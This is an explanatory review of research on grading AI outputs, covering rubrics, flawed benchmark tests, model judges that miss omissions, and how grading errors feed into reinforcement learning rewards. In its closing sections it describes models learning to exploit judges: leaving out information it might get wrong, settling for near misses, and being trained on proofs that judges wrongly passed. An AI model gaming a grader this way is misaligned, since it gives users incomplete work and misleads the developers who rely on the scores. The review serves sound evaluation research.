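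In this check, both raters scored the 25 outputs lower than the AI judge did, averaging 3.04 and 3.20, so the judge's full marks were probably too generous. The check cannot confirm the figures of 25.7% and 58.6%, because Peng chose the sample based on the judge's scores. The raters also weren't users. Peng invented the tasks, so the "intent" in this study is a specification written beforehand and has the same weaknesses as any other.

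In a smaller experiment with three models and Chinese prompts, Peng changed how much importance the prompt attached to each part of the intent. When Peng distorted these priorities at random by up to 30%, fidelity stayed between 0.959 and 0.994, about the same as with correct or equal priorities. When Peng swapped the priorities of the most and least important parts, fidelity fell to between 0.750 and 0.861. Peng did not test whether the same holds when an assistant misjudges the priorities itself. If it does, an assistant that gives slightly too much weight to the wording of the note to Dana will probably still book a good time, but one that puts the wording first and the time last may not.

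### Good answers that strict scoring rejects

A specification can also be so strict that it fails outputs the user would have been happy with. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) scored answers to mathematics and reasoning questions in two ways. Strict scoring accepted a correct answer only in the required format, inside a box. Content scoring also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. Three of the researchers checked a sample by hand without knowing either method's scores. They judged 98.1% of the 215 answers in the sample that only content scoring had accepted to be correct.

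The 98.1% does not show that strict scoring is nearly always wrong when it rejects an answer, because it leaves out every answer that both methods rejected. The researchers also deliberately filled three quarters of the sample with answers on which the two methods disagreed. But strict scoring can greatly affect a single model's results. One Qwen model left out the box in 31,129 of 38,251 answers to grade-school mathematics problems, so strict scoring would have rejected most of its answers for an omission that few human readers would mind.

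Whether the format is part of the user's intent depends on who or what will use the answer. A person can read "15:00" as easily as "3 p.m.", but a calendar program that accepts only one of them will reject the other. A grader should use strict scoring if a program that uses the answer needs a particular format, and content scoring otherwise.

A coding benchmark can contain some tests that are too strict and others that are too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public programming tasks. The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some tests enforced details that weren't in the prompt, so they rejected working code. Others checked too little of the requested feature, so incomplete code could pass. An automated review counted 200 broken tasks, and a group of experienced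 engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

The engineers and the automated review differed most over tests that checked too little. This was the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the automated review. A missing requirement is presumably harder to notice than an unreasonable one, because only the unreasonable one is written down.

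### Flawed criteria in medical rubrics

Rubrics written by experts have similar faults. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examined HealthBench Professional, in which physicians wrote 1,135 criteria for grading AI answers in 525 medical conversations. An AI judge flagged 65.4% of the criteria as misaligned (testing the wrong thing) or rigid (demanding something needlessly narrow). It also judged that the rubrics for 97.7% of the conversations lacked a criterion that the prompt implied.

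These rates are hard to trust because five AI judges disagreed about which criteria were faulty. Their average kappa for each kind of fault was between 0.08 and 0.30. Yet when the same models used the criteria to grade answers, their kappas were between 0.74 and 0.88. They could apply a criterion consistently without agreeing on whether it was a good one, so high agreement between graders is weak evidence that their rubric is good. By majority vote, the five judges still found 55.9% of the criteria rigid or misaligned, but no physician checked these verdicts.

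Dixit and Hosseini have firmer evidence about bundled criteria, which combine several requirements in one item. They split each bundle into separate criteria, divided its points equally among them, and had the same AI model grade the same answers again. Suppose a 6-point criterion lists three pieces of advice. If it requires "at least one of" them and the answer includes one, the answer gets 6 points before the split and 2 after. If it requires "all of" them and the answer includes two, the score rises from 0 to 4.

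The scores changed as predicted. In the conversations with "at least one of" bundles, splitting the bundles lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points, depending on the grader and the model that wrote the answers. In those with "all of" bundles, one test showed a gain of 18.9 points. A grader who had simply become harsher or more lenient would have moved both sets of scores in the same direction. The ranking of the six models stayed the same, so bundling matters less for choosing a model than for deciding whether a particular answer is good enough.

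Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that splitting a bundle doesn't necessarily make the score more valid. If an assistant can tell Dana the new time by mail, by text or through the calendar, one message is enough, and a rubric that gave a third of the points for each would reward it for telling her three times. Requiring every part can be just as deliberate, since moving the meeting is of little use unless Dana hears about it. Someone who knows the user's purpose has to decide which kind of scoring fits.

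### Whether grades predict acceptance

Testing criterion validity requires an outcome to compare the grades with. Open-source projects provide one, because their maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. The changes were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to check fixes for real software problems.

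The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, after adjusting for disagreement among maintainers. They also reviewed 47 changes written by people that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest approval rate anyone could expect, so a model with an approval rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests.

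Some of the rejected changes were near misses that solved the problem but were wordy or didn't follow the project's style rules. Others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the original problem, which the tests should have caught. Valid solutions rarely failed the tests. When maintainers reviewed changes that had failed, they found valid solutions for only one of 27 problems.

The maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written changes, but judged the changes on average to be 90% of the way to acceptable. People evidently agree more on whether work is nearly done than on whether its last small faults matter.

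METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Human developers usually get comments from reviewers and try again, while the models had one attempt. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since.

Acceptance is also a flawed measure of quality, partly because maintainers let faults through. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers accepted 73.5% of AI-written changes meant to tidy up existing code, and that many of these introduced new quality problems. In *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026), developers accepted 61.4% of 387 changes to the files that control how software is built, mostly right after automated checks had passed. The checks appear to predict acceptance well in that study, but if developers accepted the changes because the checks had passed,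 their decisions are not independent evidence that the checks are valid.

Maintainers can also turn down good work. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) analyzed 8,106 bug fixes by AI agents. Besides failed tests, the most common reason for not merging a fix was that another change had already solved the problem. Some maintainers also distrust AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers whether, once a change had passed automated checks, they would accept it without asking for further explanation. For documentation updates, 85.4% were willing if a person had written the change and 66.9% if an AI system had. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers' only stated reason for rejecting a change was that it looked AI-generated. METR avoided this problem by hiding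 whether a person or an AI system had written each change.

An assistant's user may likewise accept or reject a near miss for reasons mostly unrelated to its quality. The user might keep the 11:30 booking only because moving the meeting again would annoy Dana. In NIST's questionnaire, people said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip an application had suggested, and then explained their answers. Such explanations would help a grader tell whether a user was satisfied with a result or only put up with it.

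### The pull of fluency and confidence

Graders also respond to how an output sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave AI models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious, then had crowdworkers mark the errors in their answers. The researchers also marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves for comparison. The crowdworkers missed factual errors and places where an answer changed information from the request, and they missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also reports that evaluators recognized fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent.

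This weakens the construct validity of holistic scores in particular. When Hosking and colleagues had other crowdworkers rate overall quality from 1 to 5, a refusal to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors and altered information lowered it much less. A wrong time in an assistant's note to Dana is altered information of this kind.

Scoring each criterion separately doesn't fully solve the problem. When researchers showed crowdworkers answers to a different request, the crowdworkers rightly marked them as irrelevant but also marked more factual errors in them, even though the facts were no worse. They seem to have formed a general impression first and let it influence the other marks.

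An explanation given with an answer can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI model's answers, half of them wrong. The participants had to judge whether each answer was right, and most could not work it out for themselves. The table's acceptance rates for wrong answers follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

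| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by about 2. With 25 people in each group, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The arguments for and against raised acceptance of correct answers by about 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by about 6. The summary had smaller effects in the same directions.

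A grading team could try the same approach by having graders write down one reason an output might fail the user before they score it. A grader who has to find a fault in a polite, confident message like "Done, your meeting is now on Friday afternoon" is more likely to open the calendar and check the time.

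## Can AI models grade near misses reliably?

AI models can grade near misses almost as well as experts when a rubric lists each fact to check. They do much worse when they have to find a fault the rubric doesn't list, or decide how much credit a nearly correct output deserves.

### What a model judge receives

A model judge is an AI model that someone has instructed to grade other AI outputs. Its prompt has up to five parts. For output B, the 11:30 a.m. booking, they might look like this:

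| Part | Example | What goes wrong if it is missing or poor |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's message about the meeting with Dana | The judge doesn't know that the user wanted an afternoon |
| Output | The calendar before and after, the note to Dana and the confirmation | A judge that sees only the confirmation has to trust the assistant about the time |
| Reference answer (optional) | A meeting on Friday at 2 p.m. and a note giving that time | The judge has to work out a correct booking itself |
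| Rubric | "The meeting starts between noon and 5 p.m. A morning booking is costly." | The judge applies its own idea of severity |
| Requested verdict | Harmless, costly or harmful, with a reason | A yes-or-no verdict leaves no place for a near miss |

The rubric probably matters most for near misses. A reference answer helps the judge find a difference, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters. If the reference answer is a 2 p.m. booking, a judge that compares too literally would mark down a 3 p.m. booking that the user would have been happy with.

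Severity is especially hard to judge without written guidance. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two models grade how important the same clinical details were. Without a rubric, the models agreed with a kappa of 0.177. With a rubric, kappa was 0.662, but this came from a different pair of models grading a larger set of details, so the rubric may not explain the whole gain.

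### Good averages, unreliable single grades

Luong and colleagues built a judge called ProofAutoGrader by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a problem, a proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. They used it to grade proofs by 14 public models, then compared each model's average grade with the average from human experts. The correlation was 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones.

They also released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs with expert grades, to test judges on single proofs. The judge sees only the problem and the proof, and classifies the proof as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The four classes are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model, o3, was right 54% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 44.3% of the time.

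Luong and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, the correlations came from averages over 30 problems, which smooth out errors on single proofs. Second, ProofAutoGrader had reference solutions and guidelines that the judges on IMO-GradingBench lacked. Both conditions changed at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

If a judge's grades are typically off by 2 points in a random direction, averaging over 30 proofs is enough to reduce the typical error to 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. Correlation also ignores constant differences, so a judge that gave every system one point more than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. The systems were also easy to tell apart, since the experts' scores on the basic problems ranged from about 12% to over 80%. Among 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation on advanced problems was lower, at 0.87.

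AI graders do particularly badly on near misses. *Hyperagents* (2026) breaks down ProofAutoGrader's verdicts by the grade experts gave. The reported figures imply that experts graded about 162 proofs as "almost" correct. ProofAutoGrader graded 98 of these as correct, 27 as incorrect and only 13 as almost correct. An improved judge graded 43 of them as almost correct, but it still graded 70 as correct, and it identified fewer of the fully correct proofs. *RefGrader* similarly found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably flagged wrong proofs but had trouble assigning partial credit.

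### Newer models on the same proofs

Models from 2026 do well on a simpler version of the task. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave judges 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench along with reference solutions, and counted a score of 6 or 7 as a pass. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human pass/fail decision on 85.5% of proofs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is more informative. It was 0.68 for Claude and about 0.65 for Gemini.

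These figures can't be compared with o3's 54%, because the judges had references and only two classes to choose from. The pass mark also puts almost correct proofs in the same class as perfect ones, so a judge could score 100% without telling the two apart.

The choice of pass mark changes what such a test measures. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) counted only a 7 as correct in its main results. When it also accepted a 6, most judges' accuracy and consistency changed, because proofs with small deductions now counted as correct.

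Reference solutions seem to partly make up for a weaker judge. Cheap models trailed the best ones by about 10% in that study, which gave them no references. Grayzel found that, with references, the best cheap models matched the expensive ones on pass/fail decisions, at as little as a hundredth of the cost. The expensive models still ranked proofs somewhat more like the human graders did, and grading near misses is closer to ranking than to pass/fail decisions.

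Combining judges helped keep bad proofs out. When Grayzel accepted only proofs that three cheap models all passed, human graders had still failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs. With a majority vote, they had failed about one in four.

Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models on their Olympiad proofs with planted errors, and none agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. They then tried making the judge consider every possible grade. In their method, a model writes a case for each grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly picks one of these cases and rates how fair it is. At each step it picks the grade with the highest value of

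average rating so far + c × √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of the current round, n is how often the model has already rated that grade, and c controls how much it explores. The second term is larger for grades it has rarely considered, so it doesn't settle too early on the first plausible one. This reduced grading error by 14% compared with an earlier automatic grader. The method suits near misses because it makes the judge weigh the argument for a 6 even when a 7 was its first impression.

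### Information that should be there but isn't

When a note omits a time, a judge has no text to point to as it would if the time were wrong. Fox and colleagues tested this with clinical notes that summarize a consultation. They made 500 pairs, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. The copy left out a fact from the consultation in 298 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202.

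The first test measured how often a judge scored the faulty copy below the sound one, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score 0.50. Across eight judge setups, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

In practice, a judge grades one note at a time, without a sound copy for comparison, and none of the eight set-ups was usable under those conditions. The two that flagged the most omissions caught 40% to 42% of the faulty notes, but they also flagged about 32% of the sound ones. Rewording the instructions, asking the judge eight times and combining the answers, and letting another program rewrite the prompt all failed to fix this.

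The judges in these tests had to answer without reasoning first. When the researchers let one reason at length, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. Its score on added and altered content also rose, so the gap between the two scores remained.

Changing the task helped more. The researchers had a model list the facts established in the consultation and then check the note for each one, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. One version used separate steps, in which the model listed the facts without seeing the note, graded their importance, and flagged the note if any critical fact was absent. The other put the whole procedure into a single prompt and gave the model room to reason.

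| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight original set-ups, at a tolerable rate of false alarms | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the better method missed almost two thirds of the faulty notes, and people may not do much better. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, but they caught omissions about as often as other errors.

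When the researchers gave a judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its performance rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. It reached 0.79 when the judge gave a separate verdict on each fact. Averaging those verdicts then lost much of the benefit. A typical list had about 38 facts, so one missing fact barely changed the average, which was 95.3% for sound notes and 92.9% for faulty ones. On a smaller set of notes, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions, while flagging notes whose average fell below a cut-off caught 7.6% with the same rate of false alarms.

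Both methods nearly always missed an omission when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such cases, and the rule about critical facts caught none. These may be the mildest omissions, since a careful reader could still find the fact, but a doctor who checks only the allergy section would miss an allergy mentioned elsewhere.

The evidence on severity is thin. An independent clinician used the researchers' rubric to grade 12 findings from a related study without seeing the earlier grades. Nine matched exactly and three were one grade apart. With so few findings, the true rate of exact matches could be anywhere from about 47% to 91%. In another check, a physician on the research team re-graded ten missing facts that the model had rated critical. The physician agreed that one was critical when working blind, and that six were after a second look with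 more context. The physician considered all ten clinically relevant, so the model had mostly found real omissions but overrated their severity.

### Seven planted faults

A fault can also be plainly visible yet hardly affect the grade. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models graded a project about earthquakes against a 26-item rubric. Alexander made seven copies of the project, planted one fault in each, and had every model grade each copy three times.

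| Planted fault | Average of seven graders | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 82% |
| Invented data, described as downloaded | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Model leaves out an adjustment that the paper describes | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| Wrong main finding in the headline | 92% | 89% | 82% |
| Tests that check nothing | 92% | 92% | 80% |
| Wrong source named for the data | 93% | 91% | 83% |
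| Causal claim from a model that shows only an association | 93% | 91% | 85% |
| Broken reference to a table | 95% | 94% | 84% |

Only the invented data lowered the average score substantially, and the instructions required a zero for it. Six of the seven models gave that zero, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every copy 100%.

A small deduction doesn't prove that a grader missed the fault, because with 108 points spread over 26 items, it could notice a wrong headline, take a few points off one item and still award 89%. Either way, a project with a false main finding would look nearly perfect to the user. The score changes are also hard to tell from noise. When the same model graded the same submission three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average. The test used only one project, so other projects might give different results.

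Some of the models were also much stricter than people. On 56 student projects marked out of 100, GPT-6 Sol's marks averaged 48 points below those of teaching assistants, though the two sets of marks tended to rank the projects similarly, with a correlation of 0.61. A grade of 60 from such a model means little until someone has compared its grades with human ones.

### Where judges come close to people

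The best evidence for model judges comes from *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks that involve drawings, charts and other visual material. Experts wrote an average of about 71 criteria for each task. Each criterion states the expected value or property, so the judge can check the work without redoing the task. The judge can also open the finished files, look at rendered pages and run code to inspect a spreadsheet's formulas.

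On 50 tasks, the judge agreed with human experts on 96.2% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.91. The experts agreed with each other on 99.8%, which shows that the criteria left little room for opinion. The criteria defined in advance what counted as an error, and each criterion had a weight from 1 to 5, so neither the judge nor the human graders had to assess severity.

The remaining errors are concentrated where near misses occur. The judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts had failed, and failed 2.1% of those they had passed. The wrong passes came mainly from leniency in borderline cases, such as giving credit when the right value appeared somewhere in the work but the agent had committed to a different one. If the error rate of 3.8% per criterion held for all 71 criteria in a typical task, the judge would give between two and three wrong verdicts per task. The comparison covered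 only the more heavily weighted criteria, so the rate for small formatting faults may differ.

GPT-6 Luna was the judge in MKA and also graded the earthquake project, where it took only 1 to 11 points off for the six faults other than invented data. It therefore looked nearly as good as an expert in MKA but rather insensitive in the earthquake project. The difference probably lies in the rubric and the tools. MKA specified which values to look for and let the judge open the files, while Alexander's rubric had broad items such as "Results" and "Discussion". MKA also measures agreement on single criteria, whereas Alexander's experiment measures total marks.

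*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, found that judges can also do reasonably well with broader rubrics. The researchers tested five ways of instructing a judge on school essays, biology questions, an automated DNA-ordering task, and replies to harmful requests. Giving the judge one plain rubric in a single prompt worked best overall, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker automatic graders.

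With this method, GPT-4.1's error on the essays was 3 percentage points lower than that of people without special training. On the biology questions it was 1.5 points lower, which could be due to chance. Only three non-experts graded each set, so this is a lower standard than the one in MKA. The AI judge cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders. The models tested are now old, and current ones may do better.

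RAND favored a single prompt, while the clinical study got better results by checking facts one by one. The results may differ because the studies divided up different things. In the RAND study, Dev and colleagues had a model break a general rubric into smaller weighted criteria, which often made the grades worse. In the clinical study, Fox and colleagues also found little benefit from splitting a judgment into several general qualities, but a list of concrete facts helped. RAND's closest equivalent was to check each required item in a biology answer separately. That appeared to help the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, though most of these differences were within the margin of error.

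For the meeting request, a judge should therefore get specific questions, including whether all the other meetings stayed where they were. If the judge is asked only whether the assistant moved Dana's meeting, it might not check the rest of the calendar and could pass output D, which moved every Thursday meeting.

### When grades become training rewards

Developers can also use grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. A grading error then affects what the model learns as well as what the developer believes about the model.

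Pass/fail rewards give a model little to learn from when it rarely succeeds. Suppose an assistant gets a difficult request completely right 1% of the time and makes eight attempts. The chance that all eight fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. Every attempt then gets a zero, and training cannot favor one that booked the meeting for the wrong half of Friday over one that canceled it. Partial credit solves this by giving the closer attempt a higher reward.

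But partial credit can also teach a model to stop at almost right. Suppose the assistant can choose between two approaches. It can take the first free slot on Friday, which reliably produces a near miss, or it can try to coordinate several calendars, which produces a perfect booking with probability p and otherwise fails completely. If a perfect booking earns 1, a failure 0 and a near miss c, the average reward is c for the first approach and p for the second. Training will favor the near miss whenever

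c > p

If a near miss earns 0.8, and a harder approach works 70% of the time but otherwise earns nothing, the assistant scores higher on average by settling for the near miss. On the IMO-ProofBench scale, an almost correct proof earns 6 points out of 7, or about 0.86. A model would therefore need more than an 86% chance of a perfect proof for the attempt to raise its expected score.

A developer who rewards only perfect outputs needs a judge that can recognize a near miss. ProofAutoGrader marked about 60% of almost correct proofs as correct. If a developer gave a reward of 1 to proofs it marked correct and 0 to the rest, almost correct proofs would earn about 0.6 on average.

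Training a model on a judge's verdicts can also make the judge's errors more common, because it rewards whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Searching for an answer that satisfies a judge has a similar effect. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that generated many proofs at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and submitted those that passed a panel of model judges. Official graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point out of seven on each of the other two. A separate jury of models had also credited proofs on those two problems. The system still won a gold medal, but a model trained on those judges' verdicts would have learned from the two bad proofs as if they were good.

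Judges' weakness at detecting omissions could be particularly harmful. If a judge penalizes wrong statements but seldom detects missing ones, a model can raise its score by leaving out anything it might get wrong. An assistant trained this way might stop telling Dana the new time, because omitting it would be penalized less often than getting it wrong.

High marks can also leave a model with nothing to improve. In Alexander's main experiment, models revised their projects after seeing a grader's marks and comments. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave full marks to 51% of the submissions it graded, and projects that reached 100% usually stayed there. The projects it graded gained 13 points over two revisions, while those graded by GPT-6 Luna gained 22. The experiment involved no training, and Gemini's generous first marks also left less room for gains. In training, giving every attempt full marks provides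 no more signal than failing every attempt.

The inequality suggests changing the credit for near misses as the model improves. While p is close to zero, a near miss is progress and deserves a reward. Once the model sometimes gets the task completely right, the developer can lower c below p so that the harder approach earns more reward on average. Where possible, the developer should also replace the judge with a program. For example, a short program can check whether a meeting starts between noon and 5 p.m., and it will reject an 11:30 start.
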